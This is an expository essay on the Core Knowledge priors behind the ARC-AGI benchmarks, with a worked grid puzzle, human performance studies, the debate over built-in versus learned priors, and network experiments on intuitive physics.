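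Persistence means that an object still exists when another shape or stray coloured cells cover part of it. Objects in the input also often reappear in the output, perhaps moved or turned. Contact matters in puzzles where one shape slides until it touches another, or a line grows across the grid and bounces off an obstacle.

The goal-directedness prior lets a solver see the input and output grids as the start and end of a purposeful action, although nothing in them moves. In one of Chollet's examples, a line turns at obstacles and reaches its goal efficiently. He says solvers may not strictly need this prior, but it is likely to help.

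The number and counting priors include sorting objects by size, finding the most common shape, repeating a pattern a set number of times, and simple addition and subtraction. All quantities are smaller than about ten.

The priors about basic geometry and topology are the most varied. They cover lines and rectangles, symmetry, rotation, enlarging and shrinking, stretching, connecting points, projecting at right angles, copying, and whether something is inside or outside a boundary.

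### One puzzle, step by step

Consider a small puzzle with two demonstrations. In one, a green square ring surrounds a single black cell, which turns yellow in the output. In the other, a green rectangle surrounds two black cells, and both turn yellow. Nothing else changes. The test input is this 6-by-6 grid, where 0 stands for black and 3 for green:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0
3 3 3 0 3 0
3 0 3 0 3 0
3 0 3 3 3 0
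3 0 0 0 3 0
3 3 3 3 3 0
```

A closed green outline surrounds five black cells that form an L. A green stub rises from the right side of the outline, with a notch between them that is two cells deep and open at the top.

The solver begins by treating joined green cells as one object and the black cells as background, which requires cohesion. When it then compares each demonstration's input with its output, persistence lets it recognise the green shape as the same object in both, so it only has to explain the changes to the black cells. The changed cells all lie inside the outline, which is a topological property.

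To apply the rule, the solver can start from any black cell in the top row and move through neighbouring black cells, up, down or sideways. It reaches 13 cells this way, including the notch. The five it can't reach are inside, and it colours them yellow (4):

```
0 0 0 0 0 0
3 3 3 0 3 0
3 4 3 0 3 0
3 4 3 3 3 0
3 4 4 4 3 0
3 3 3 3 3 0
```

The puzzle doesn't require counting or the idea of a goal, though some people may bring in a goal by thinking of pouring paint into a container.

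The demonstrations also fit a different rule, which colours a black cell yellow if its row has green somewhere on both sides of it. In the test grid, this rule would also wrongly fill the notch. A solver that answers correctly must therefore have some reason beyond the demonstrations to prefer the idea of "inside".

*Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2024) included two puzzles that could be solved either by using inside and outside or by removing certain rows or columns. People preferred inside and outside, using it in 115 of 141 valid answers (82%).

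A program that reads text receives the same grid as a single row of symbols:

```
000000333030303030303330300030333330
```

The cell in row r and column c is now symbol number 6 × (r − 1) + c. Cells that were side by side in the grid are still next to each other, but a cell and the one below it are six symbols apart, and would be 30 apart in a grid 30 cells wide. The last cell of each row is also next to the first cell of the following row, although they lie on opposite sides of the grid.

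Symbols 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 are all zeros with a 3 on either side. Only symbols 14 and 20 are inside the outline; the other four belong to the notch or the right-hand margin. To tell them apart, the reader has to work out how long the rows are and then repeatedly check the symbols six places before and after each zero. Line breaks would mark the ends of the rows, but the reader would still have to line up the columns.

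The text contains everything the picture does, yet people see the outline and the notch in the picture without any such work. Chollet defines a grid as an array of symbols, which are usually shown as colours, so people receive the puzzles in a form that suits their eyesight. A text reader needs to know that the symbols form a two-dimensional surface, a prior that Chollet's list doesn't mention. It can also make mistakes that no viewer would. Some language models that Opiełka and colleagues tested appeared to treat colour codes as quantities and subtract one colour from another.

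### How the list compares with Core Knowledge

Chollet's categories match the four systems in the earlier version of Spelke's theory. Spelke and Kinzler's *Core Knowledge* (2007) describes the fourth system as one for places, while Kinzler and Spelke's *Core systems in human cognition* (2007) describes it as one for "geometrical forms". Spelke now treats the two as separate, but Chollet combines them. His summary of the theory describes a system for navigation, but the geometry he lists for the puzzles consists mostly of shapes and operations on them. The puzzles are static grids with no surroundings to navigate, so they make little use of the place system, for which the evidence is much better than for the system for forms.

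The objects in the puzzles only partly resemble the ones infants expect, so a solver with an infant's object system would have to set parts of it aside. Infants expect an inanimate object to start moving when something touches it. In the puzzle where a red shape slides towards a blue one, the red shape stops on contact, but nothing touches it to start it moving. In Spelke's theory, only agents move by themselves. ARC objects also multiply, grow and change colour. In describing Core Knowledge, Chollet writes that objects do not suddenly materialize, yet his list of priors includes copying them.

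ARC's number prior also matches Core Knowledge only loosely. Infants keep exact track of about three objects and judge the size of larger groups only roughly. Telling seven shapes from eight takes counting, which children learn from other people.

Several of the abilities on Chollet's list have no clear place in Core Knowledge, and they probably have different origins. Rotation looks learned, because the evidence for it in infants is weak and it resembles the items that the Mundurukú found hardest. School may help, since American adults outscored the Mundurukú, though the two groups differ in many other ways. Enlarging shapes and projecting lines at right angles may also come from school, since they resemble exercises on squared paper.

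Symmetry is less clearly a Core Knowledge prior. In the tests with four-sided shapes, regularity helped people with little or no schooling but not baboons, so sensitivity to regular shapes seems not to depend on schooling but may not be old in evolutionary terms. It could be specific to humans, or children could learn it from the manufactured objects around them. Some ARC puzzles require completing a half-hidden symmetrical pattern, which is harder than noticing that a shape is regular.

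Removing noise conflicts with a simple reading of cohesion. A lone blue cell on a green rectangle is a bounded patch of one colour, so it could count as an object. A person who removes it assumes that scattered specks don't belong to the scene, an assumption that could easily come from experience with dirty or badly printed pictures.

The list doesn't include a preference for simple rules. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world from assumptions about how to learn. He regards those assumptions as part of intelligence itself, so he doesn't try to control for them. He also doesn't expect the shortest program that fits the demonstrations to be the right one. What counts as simple depends partly on the other priors. In the puzzle with the notch, "fill the inside" is a short rule only if the solver already has the notion of an inside. For a solver that starts from rows of digits, looking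 for a 3 to the left and right is a shorter rule.

ARC's list of priors leaves out Spelke's system for social beings, and the puzzles make little use of what her form system represents about plants and tools. Most of the evidence about how infants understand objects concerns things that move or go out of sight, which static grids can only suggest.

ARC-AGI-2 adds a requirement that is hard to trace to any core system. In one puzzle, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key, and each shows which colour to give the shapes with the same number of holes. Chollet and colleagues call this in-context symbol definition. The symbols can be new to the solver, but the solver must be willing to let one thing stand for another, which anyone who has used a map has practised.

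Chollet wrote in 2019 that it was unclear whether ARC, his own benchmark, captured innate human priors correctly. He considered this a weakness and wrote that such a test should change as the science of those priors improved.

### How well children and adults do

If the puzzles required only what infants know, we might expect young children to solve simple ones. Opiełka and colleagues tested this at a science museum in Amsterdam, using simplified puzzles because they considered the originals too hard for children. The puzzles in the easiest set had 3-by-3 grids and only one demonstration each. Children aged 3 to 5 solved 17% of these puzzles, those aged 6 to 8 solved 50%, and those aged 9 to 11 solved 74%. Visitors aged 12 and over solved 80%.

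Copying one of the grids was the most common mistake among children under 9. Children aged 3 to 5 presumably see the coloured squares as objects, so most of what they lack is probably the ability to find a relation between two grids and apply it to a third. That fits Spelke's view that core systems are only a starting point. But the children were tested in a noisy museum, parents sometimes helped, and the instructions varied. Scores also rose fastest at the ages when Dutch children start formal lessons, so the study can't separate the effects of schooling from those of growing up.

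*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of adults on the original puzzles. The researchers recruited 1,729 people online and gave most of them five puzzles each. On average, people solved 76% of the public training puzzles and 64% of the harder public evaluation puzzles with three tries, and 60% and 48% with one. About a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles dropped out before finishing, so the researchers estimate that the true three-try average for those puzzles is between 56% and 69%.

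These averages are lower than the figures people often quote for human performance. Two people who took the private test set of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. In *H-ARC*, 790 of the 800 puzzles were each solved by at least one person, but 17% of those given evaluation puzzles solved none of theirs. So people as a group can solve ARC, and so can some individuals. If everyone has the priors, differences this large must come from something else, such as reasoning ability, effort or practice with similar puzzles.

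Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, studied what makes a puzzle hard. They chose 75 training puzzles, and three raters sorted them into four categories based on Chollet's list: objectness (20 puzzles), geometry and pattern (31), number (15) and goal-directedness (9). Forty adults supervised by video call solved 90% within three tries, and 220 adults working online solved 80%. The online average excludes 13 people who solved ten puzzles or fewer.

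In the supervised group, difficulty did not differ significantly between the categories. It rose with the complexity of the rule, judged by how many concepts the rule combined and how they interacted. This might suggest that all four families of priors are equally available to adults, but it is little evidence of where the priors came from, because adults have had decades to learn whatever they were not born with. The online group, for example, averaged 15 years of education.

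Even so, adults had trouble with rotation. In one puzzle, they had to complete a rotating pattern by adding a red segment. Fifty-four of the online participants got it right on the first try, but more gave one of the same three wrong answers.

Ahn and colleagues also tested Chollet's prediction that practice on the training puzzles would not make people better at new ones. Over a session of up to 75 puzzles, people started drawing their answers sooner but became slightly less accurate. This supports the idea that adults already have what they need to solve the puzzles, though tiredness over two hours could have hidden a small benefit from practice.

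ARC-AGI-2 was the first version of the benchmark that its own team tested on people at a large scale. Chollet and colleagues paid 407 adults to work on candidate puzzles in a conference room. Participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted. For the puzzles the team kept, they solved 66% counting by grid, or 75% counting by puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported a panel average of 60% when it launched the benchmark.

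It also reported a panel score of 100%, which follows because the team kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. Performance was not clearly related to participants' occupation, programming skill or background in mathematics. This is good evidence that the puzzles don't require specialist knowledge, but weaker evidence that they require only Core Knowledge, because people in all these groups could have learned to read diagrams and count exactly.

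### What ARC-AGI-3 assumes

The third-generation games bring back time and movement. *ARC-AGI-3* lists objectness, basic geometry and topology, agents with intentions, and "basic physics", which covers gravity, momentum and bouncing. Number is not on the list. Every adult knows about momentum, but young infants did not seem to expect the smooth motion that inertia requires, so there is little reason to call it core knowledge.

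Reviewers discussed each game idea before anyone built it. Automated players then pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps to check that luck could not beat any level after the introductory one, which the designers allowed a random player to pass occasionally. The limit was one random success in 10,000 attempts at a level. To test for novelty, the designers checked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

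At least ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the designers considered only games that two or more people had completed. The report lists 486 participants and 414 candidate games, 135 of which are in the benchmark. But ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published with the data, lists 458 participants.

The published results for the 25 public games add up to 145 completed games in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. Many players who failed still got through several levels. The designers made the public games easier than the private ones.

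None of these checks directly tests whether the games require only Core Knowledge. Random play shows that luck isn't enough, and the public trials show that some adults can win without training. The designers used their own judgement to decide whether a game relies on learned conventions. People and AI systems are both told that they are playing a game and should try to win, and one public game gives the player three lives, which anyone who has played video games will recognize. A player could discover what the lives do by losing them, but someone who already knows has less to learn. A trial with young children, or with adults who have never played video games, would be a better test of what the games take for granted.

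## Arguments about where the priors must come from

Some researchers want designers to build notions such as object, place and goal into a machine before learning starts, while others want as little as possible built in and the rest learned from data. Chollet's measure of intelligence allows either source, but a system scores lower for any relevant knowledge it starts with.

### Why every learner needs some bias

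Examples alone never determine the answer to a new case. Suppose a learner has studied some grids and must now answer yes or no for ten others. There are 1,024 (2^10) possible sets of answers, all consistent with the grids it has studied. For each new grid, the answer is yes in half of these sets and no in the other half. A learner that considers all the sets equally likely can therefore only guess, however many examples it has seen. To do better, it must favour some sets over others, and this helps only if the sets it favours are more likely to be correct.

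Chollet gives an example in which two sensible preferences clash. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true, and must label −0.1. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero", which labels the new point false. A learner that copies the label of the nearest known point labels it true, which is correct in his example.

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes cognition as a function of four things:

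cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be almost zero. Marcus cites mathematical results showing that neither *a* nor *r* can be zero.

Neural networks, for instance, have a bias towards continuity, which means they tend to give similar answers to similar inputs. This works well for photographs, where changing one pixel rarely matters, but badly for the puzzle in which the solver fills the inside of a green outline. Deleting one green cell from the top of the outline joins the inside to the outside, so none of the five cells should turn yellow. A network with only this general bias has to learn from data that one cell can matter so much.

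### What a prior saves

The benefit of a prior can be expressed in bits. Suppose a programmer has written a library of 100 operations for grid puzzles. With this library, the outline puzzle might take three steps: find the green shape, find the cells inside it, and colour them yellow. Picking one operation out of 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so specifying the whole program takes about 20 bits.

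If the library instead has only 30 general operations, such as reading a cell, comparing two numbers and repeating a step, each choice takes fewer bits, about 4.9, but the program might need twenty steps, or about 98 bits in total. A blind search has to consider about 2^20 programs (roughly a million) with the first library and about 2^98 with the second. At a billion programs a second, the smaller search takes about a thousandth of a second and the larger one about ten trillion years.

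If these figures stand in for the shortest descriptions in Chollet's formula, a system with the special library has priors of (98 − 20) / 98, or about 0.8, on this puzzle. Describing the library itself takes some 3,400 bits if each of its 100 operations replaces about seven general steps. With the library, each puzzle like this one takes 78 fewer bits, so the reduction makes up for the library's own length after about 44 puzzles, provided they keep needing its operations.

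Adding more operations can lengthen the search. With 1,000 of them, each choice takes about 10 bits to specify and a three-step program about 30, which makes the search a thousand times longer. The search returns to its earlier length only if the extra operations cut the program to two steps. This is a numerical version of Spelke's "curse of a compositional mind". In an email that Marcus quotes, she gives a related reason to expect few core systems, which is that an infant with many of them would need more information to know which to use. The example also supports Margolis and Laurence's reply that a small stock of ideas does not protect against the curse, since the learner with 30 operations faces by far the longest search.

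They suggest that children might instead have rules of thumb that restrict which ideas they try. A machine could learn such rules. Suppose a network trained on many solved puzzles gives the correct next operation a probability of one half at each step. Each step then takes one bit to specify, so the twenty-step program takes 20 bits, the same as three steps from the special library, and nobody had to write an operation for finding the inside of a shape. The solver needs about 78 bits of help whether they come from a programmer or from earlier data. Chollet recommended this kind of guided search in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

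### The case for building them in

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compares human and machine learning. It proposes that human-like learning depends on "start-up software", meaning abilities present early in development. It concentrates on intuitive physics, which covers how objects behave, and intuitive psychology, which covers what agents want.

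One example in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. A neural network called DQN trained on the equivalent of 924 hours of play, almost 500 times the two hours a professional player had received, but scored less than 10% as well. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but still learned slowly. The 83% version was at 19% after 116 hours and below 3.5% after two, when random play would have earned about 1.5%. Two of the paper's authors matched the professional after watching two minutes of expert play and practising for at most 20 minutes.

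One reviewer objected that people come to the game with years of relevant experience, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. The comparison therefore shows how much prior knowledge helps, but not that the knowledge must be built in. Lake and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the ingredients they propose are innate, learned or programmed.

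Lake and colleagues' work on handwritten characters is better evidence for building in structure. They wrote a program that represents each character as a sequence of pen strokes. After practice on about 150 characters from five alphabets, it could recognise a new character from a single example as well as people can. With the same practice, the best neural networks made errors 23% of the time, compared with 4% for people. With six times as much practice, their error rate was still two to three times the human one. The built-in structure thus greatly reduced the data needed, but it suited only one kind of problem, and representing pen strokes doesn't help with filling an outline. They add that a human-like system should ultimately learn this structure for itself.

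Marcus defends built-in priors more directly. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, he listed ten things he thought AI might need from the start, drawn from his own earlier work and Spelke's research on infants. The list included representations of objects, sets, places, paths and obstacles, causality, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate.

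Marcus's main case study is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind said had mastered Go "without human knowledge". He points out that its programmers gave it the rules and the layout of the board, a method for searching through possible moves, and convolution, which makes a network treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. They also encoded the fact that a rotated or reflected Go board is equivalent to the original. They left this out when they adapted the system to chess, where it is false. Marcus concludes that the program succeeded because it had the right things built in.

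Marcus is persuasive about Go, but search and convolution are much more general than a notion of objects or goals. Their use in Go is a reason to build in some structure, but it doesn't show that this structure should resemble Core Knowledge. Marcus concedes that this positive side of his argument is the weaker one. In 2018 he knew of no systematic attempt to find out what kinds of built-in knowledge help across many different problems.

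He also cites Spelke's more pointed 1994 argument that it is hard to see how a learner could get ideas as abstract as objects, sets and places by associating one experience with another. If this is right, more data of the same kind would not help. But the argument rests on nobody having found a way, so one general-purpose network that learned a usable notion of an object would answer it.

People who write ARC solvers have practical reasons to take the same side. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, designers first have to give an agent basic structures for interpreting its surroundings, and then find learning mechanisms that can build on them. With only a few demonstrations per puzzle, a solver that has no outside data has little chance of discovering those structures.

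### The case for learning them

Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. He argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding into their systems. He writes that this always helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale. Because computing power kept getting cheaper, methods that could use more of it eventually outperformed the others.

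Sutton applies the lesson to what he calls "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". This covers most of Chollet's list, but not number. Sutton considers such things too complex for anyone to write down well. He argues that designers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity on their own.

Sutton's essay also cites Go as a success for search and for learning from self-play. He and Marcus largely agree about what made the program work, though Sutton calls search a general method and Marcus counts it as innate machinery. They are also close on convolution, since Sutton accepts that modern vision networks use it. They mainly disagree about whether designers should build in more specific knowledge, such as that the world contains objects.

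Sutton's argument has a gap when applied to ARC. The history he cites concerns computing power, and cheaper computing does not by itself provide more experience. A Go program can play itself millions of times and learn from every game, but a puzzle solver gets about three demonstrations of a rule it may never see again. Developers can generate millions of practice puzzles, but someone has to design the generator. The essay gives a reason to expect that learning will outperform built-in knowledge in the long run, but it does not estimate how much data that will take.

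Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, developed a more detailed account of how structured knowledge could emerge. Lake and colleagues describe the connectionist strategy as starting with a fairly generic network and adding special ingredients only when it fails. Such networks learned to behave as if they contained the rule for English past tenses, the rules for balancing a beam, and the family tree of plants and animals. Some connectionists conclude that rules and objects are convenient descriptions of what a network does, and that the network doesn't need to contain them as separate parts. Marcus places the psychologists Elizabeth Bates and Jeff Elman in this tradition.

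Botvinick (2017) takes an intermediate position in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, a reply from DeepMind to Lake and colleagues. He accepts their list of ingredients, including the need for an internal model of the world, but wants agents to learn such models themselves, with less detailed configuration by engineers. He contrasts this approach with the character program, whose pen strokes are fixed in advance. On this view, Core Knowledge could accurately describe what a successful system ends up with, even if designers should not rely on it when deciding what to build in.

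Natural images and video may also teach ARC's priors in particular, because they contain the regularities those priors describe. Neighbouring patches of one colour usually belong to the same object (cohesion), objects usually reappear after passing behind others (persistence), and they usually change course when they collide (contact). A network predicting the next frame of a video will make fewer errors if it represents these regularities. It is less clear whether the network needs images of the real world, or whether grids and other artificial patterns with similar regularities would be enough.

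There is little doubt that a network could hold such priors. If someone wrote a program that solved the puzzles, a sufficiently large network could in principle carry out the same steps. The dispute is about whether training would find the right weights, and how much data that would take.

Lake and colleagues warn that a network might predict well without having the underlying concept. They describe a scene in which one agent heads for a box and another blocks its way. Observers see the second agent as hindering the first, and a network could reach the same judgment using the simple cue that blocking is bad. But if the box contains something harmful that the first agent doesn't know about, the blocker is helping. If the first agent knows about the harm and wants the box anyway, the blocker is being paternalistic. A network that relies on cues would need another one for each variation, whereas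 an observer who understands goals and beliefs can handle all of them. Similarly, a network that has learned how balls bounce in a box should cope with more balls, other shapes and a tilted box.

In 2016, the evidence on whether neural networks could learn intuitive physics from examples was mixed. A network called PhysNet learned to predict whether a small tower of blocks would fall, and it did as well as people on photographs of real towers. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes for that one task, and it generalized no further than from towers of two and three blocks to towers of four. Lake and colleagues said they were unsure whether a network could learn broader physics from what a child experiences.

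### Evolution and learned starting points

The distinction between built-in and learned priors is less sharp if a learner can inherit the results of earlier learning. In *A critique of pure learning*, Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and owes little to clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured brains, which let them learn very quickly. But the human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. Its roughly three billion letters can hold at most six billion bits, while the brain has well over ten trillion connections. Evolution therefore has to pass on compact rules for wiring a brain, through what Zador calls a "genomic bottleneck".

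One can think of evolution as a slow outer loop of learning, with each animal's life as a fast inner loop. Marcus rejects this comparison. He argues that if any change over time counts as learning, then so does the formation of rocks, and that calling evolution "learning" doesn't change how much prior knowledge a newborn animal has. He is right about the newborn, but the comparison still shows engineers that priors can come from an automatic process of trial and selection, without anyone writing them down.

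The same point follows from probability theory for learning within one lifetime. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two rules after seeing the examples are the prior odds multiplied by how much better one rule explains the examples than the other. In the demonstrations described above, a red shape slides three columns and stops against a blue one. "Slide until contact" and "slide three columns" explain them equally well, so the examples don't change the odds. If shapes had stopped at contact in 90 of 100 earlier puzzles of this kind, and moved a fixed distance in the other ten, a learner that had kept track would favour contact by nine to one. That preference would come from its prior, which it would have learned entirely from data.

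Lake and colleagues describe hierarchical Bayesian models that learn a general prior while they learn particular concepts. Psychologists have used such models to explain how people get better at learning words and causes. A neural network's starting weights can play a similar role to that prior. Training changes the weights in small steps, so a network trained on only three demonstrations will usually end up close to where it began. Rules near its starting point are easy to reach, and pre-training determines where that point is. Researchers have tested the idea by training chosen priors into a network's starting weights.

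The comparison between pre-training and evolution fails because evolution can pass on far less information. A genome has room only for compact rules, which tend to be general. A pre-trained model passes on all its weights, which can hold millions of specific facts and partly memorized puzzles as well as a general notion of objects. Two systems may therefore both start with learned priors while one starts with far more information that is useful on the test.

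### Priors as something to account for

Chollet's measure of intelligence is designed to count a solver's priors whether they come from a programmer or from data, since both raise the denominator of his ratio. To show why skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, he describes a lookup table that meets each new situation with the response stored for the most similar old one. With enough stored situations, the table could play any video game well, but it would be useless at the next game until someone added new entries.

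In 2019, François Chollet thought that deep learning worked much like a lookup table. He expected a solver to search for programs instead, using a "human-like reasoning DSL" with the Core Knowledge priors written into it. He also called it a fallacy to think of the mind as a randomly initialized network that is then shaped by training data, and compared this to the older fallacy of thinking of the mind as a mainframe computer.

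By June 2024, Chollet no longer thought missing priors were the obstacle. He told Patel that language models "for sure" possess core knowledge, and that they could read the grids, since a model fine-tuned on some puzzles could solve small variations of them. He thought they failed because each ARC puzzle requires a new program, and they could only retrieve programs they already had. The best language-model approach at the time, by Jack Cole, had reached 35% with a fairly small model. The model was trained on millions of generated puzzles and used test-time training. Chollet said such systems scored 1% or 2% without test-time training.

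Patel asked whether a model that scored 80% on ARC would be on track for general intelligence. "Quite possibly," Chollet answered, but he wanted to see it done by a model trained only on material related to core knowledge. When Patel pressed him, he changed the condition to training data that was not an explicit attempt to anticipate the test. This is a much weaker condition, because a model trained on most of the internet could meet it as long as nobody had chosen the data with ARC in mind.

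The concern has since shifted further towards models that know too much. In ARC Prize's analysis of the 2025 contest (ARC Prize, 2025), Chollet's co-founder Mike Knoop credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle new problems. But he considered their reasoning tied to what they know, in a way that human reasoning is not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. These are ARC's colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Knoop took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material. He listed separating knowledge from reasoning among the problems that still need new ideas. A month later, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the benchmark's defining characteristic is that nobody should be able to prepare for its tasks in advance.

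Chollet has changed his mind about whether learned models have the priors, but he still holds that priors count against a score. This principle is hard to apply to pre-training because the result depends on whether measurement starts before or after it. If measurement starts after pre-training, everything relevant that the model has learned counts as priors. A notion of "inside" then lowers the score by the same amount whether the model needed a thousand pictures or a trillion words to learn it. If measurement starts before pre-training, the data counts as experience, and Chollet's formula penalizes a model that needs to see the same information many times. Only the second method bears on whether a machine could learn the priors from as much data as a child has.

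ARC Prize reports each system's accuracy and its price per puzzle, which reflects how much computing the system used. Two systems with the same accuracy and price may have started with very different amounts of relevant knowledge.

### From infants to machines

The argument that machines need built-in priors because infants have them involves several steps, any of which can fail. An ability that appears early may still be learned, as the dispute over what newborns know shows. Even an innate ability may be one that an animal could have learned.

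Marcus gives a reason why evolution would build in such an ability. A young ibex on a cliff could die if it had to learn by falling, so it is better off with some knowledge from the start. A network in training can drop a simulated ball through a simulated floor a million times without harm. Because the network doesn't face the danger that makes innate knowledge valuable to the ibex, the ibex's biology is a poor guide to what the network needs.

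Machines also differ from animals in that developers can train a network once and copy its weights, whereas each infant has to develop its own brain. Marcus says that a robot could usefully leave the factory already able to walk. That ability could come from an engineer who programmed its gait, or from an earlier robot that spent months learning to walk before the factory copied what it had learned.

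The infant research is still useful to engineers. It identifies a small set of ideas that work in the real world, and it shows that a learner who has them early can acquire much more from modest experience. Marcus calls starting from such findings the top-down approach. He contrasts it with the reductive approach of taking a working system and removing built-in parts until it fails. If the system still works without a part, that part was unnecessary for that kind of task, though perhaps not for others. Both approaches lead to experiments whose results engineers cannot predict from the infant studies alone.

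### What each position predicts

Suppose researchers train a general-purpose network on roughly what an infant sees, then test it with half-hidden shapes and objects that go out of sight. Anyone who thinks the concept of an object must be built in should expect the network to fail, or to succeed only in scenes much like those it trained on, and should expect more data of the same kind to make little difference. A connectionist should expect the network to improve gradually and to apply what it learned to new scenes. No clear prediction for so little data follows from Sutton's argument, which is about what happens as computing power grows.

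If this argument is right, a network whose designer has given it a notion of objects should at first outperform an otherwise identical network without one, but the advantage should shrink or even reverse as training increases. If Marcus is right, the advantage should last, especially on problems unlike the training data. Both sides expect the built-in notion to help when data is scarce, so researchers need to compare the networks with several amounts of data.

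If starting weights can carry a prior, two networks with the same design but different pre-training should generalize differently from the same three demonstrations. The kind of pre-training data should matter as well as the amount. Training on simple artificial patterns might even help a puzzle solver more than training on a larger body of text, if the patterns contain more of the regularities that the puzzles use.

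If hand-written operations capture the prior knowledge people use to solve the puzzles, a solver with a good library of these operations and no outside data should also solve puzzles the library's author has never seen. Sutton would expect the solver's score to level off, with each added operation solving fewer new puzzles.

Chollet's position since 2024 implies that pre-trained models should handle objects, counting and enclosure well when the rule is familiar, and do worse as rules become less like anything in their training data. If the models instead lack the priors and rely on surface patterns, they should make mistakes even on familiar rules after changes that leave every object intact, such as new colours or a different way of writing out the grid. A high score on the original puzzles fits either account.

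## Training experiments that vary what a model sees

Researchers can control all of a neural network's training data, but they can't control everything a baby sees. They can train one design on two sets of data, or two designs on the same set, and compare what the networks predict about hidden or colliding objects. Most of these experiments use video and tests taken from infant research. A smaller number use grids, symbols and artificial languages to give a network abstract biases before training it on its main task.

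### From looking times to prediction errors

A network has no gaze to time, so researchers measure how far its predictions miss. The network receives the first frames of a clip and predicts the next ones. Many networks describe frames as lists of numbers. Researchers then add up the differences between the predicted list and the list that the network computes from the real frames:

surprise = |p₁ − a₁| + |p₂ − a₂| + … + |pₙ − aₙ|

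Surprise is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted numbers, p, and the actual ones, a. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and the network predicts (4, 7, 2) for the frame in which it should reappear. If the ball appears and the actual numbers are (4, 6, 2), the surprise is 1. If the ball never appears and they are (4, 1, 2), the surprise is 6. "Surprise" is only a name for this sum, which can be large for reasons unrelated to physics.

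In the usual test, researchers average a network's surprise over each of two matched clips, one possible and one impossible. The network is right if the impossible clip has the higher average, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Judging a single clip is harder, because a busy scene is difficult to predict even when nothing impossible happens.

The possible and impossible clips in a pair have to match closely, so designers often film two possible events and join the beginning of one to the end of the other. For example, a scene with a ball behind a screen might change to a scene with no ball while the screen hides the join. The impossible clips then contain the same frames as the possible ones, so no single frame can reveal whether a clip is possible.

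### Giving a network separate objects

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) tested how much a built-in notion of objects helps. Their network, PLATO, kept a separate code of 16 numbers for each of up to eight objects. It learned to predict each object's next code from the earlier codes of all the objects. A comparison network instead described the whole scene with a single list of 128 numbers, the same total.

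Both networks trained on simulated videos of things rolling, falling and colliding, from a collection of 300,000. None of these videos showed the events in the tests. The researchers ran each network with five random starting points and obtained these average scores:

| Concept | PLATO | Network without object codes |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity (no jumping between places) | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | 73% | 69% |
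| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness (for example, of shape) | 66% | 49% |

The comparison network's scores for continuity and inertia varied so much between runs that only the one for continuity was reliably above chance.

PLATO averaged 75% across the five concepts when the part that predicts motion was trained on only 50,000 clips, or about 28 hours of video. When that part was untrained, PLATO showed no sign of the concepts, so the object codes alone were not enough. After training, PLATO also scored 79% and 97% on two versions of Baillargeon's drawbridge test from another laboratory, which included shapes and movements absent from its training data.

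However, the simulator gave PLATO masks marking which pixels belonged to which object, and labels that followed each object from frame to frame. These inputs provided most of what Chollet means by cohesion and some of what he means by persistence. PLATO learned how objects behave, but it did not have to learn how to find them.

In preliminary work, Piloto and colleagues found a much smaller gap between networks with and without object codes when the training videos resembled the tests. This fits Marcus's view that built-in structure helps most on unfamiliar problems. But Piloto and colleagues varied the amount of training only for PLATO, so the experiment cannot show whether a network without object codes would catch up with more data.

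### Learning from ordinary video

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues at Meta and two French universities then tried to do without the masks. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), they tested V-JEPA, a network that divides a video clip into small patches, hides large blocks of them and learns to predict what is missing. It predicts a learned numerical description of the video rather than the colour of every pixel, so it can leave out unpredictable details. Its design includes the position and time of each patch but no built-in representation of objects.

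V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes that tests object permanence, continuity and shape constancy. It averaged 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other test sets. A pixel-prediction network and two models that answered questions about the videos in words did little better than untrained networks.

The averages for GRASP and InfLevel combine very different scores on individual concepts. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98% on whether an object needs support and 75% on gravity in GRASP, compared with 58% and 55% for untrained networks. It did not significantly outperform them on colour constancy, solidity or whether an object moves when another hits it. Contact is one of Chollet's three parts of objectness, so the failure on collisions matters for ARC. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may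 have to handle objects itself.

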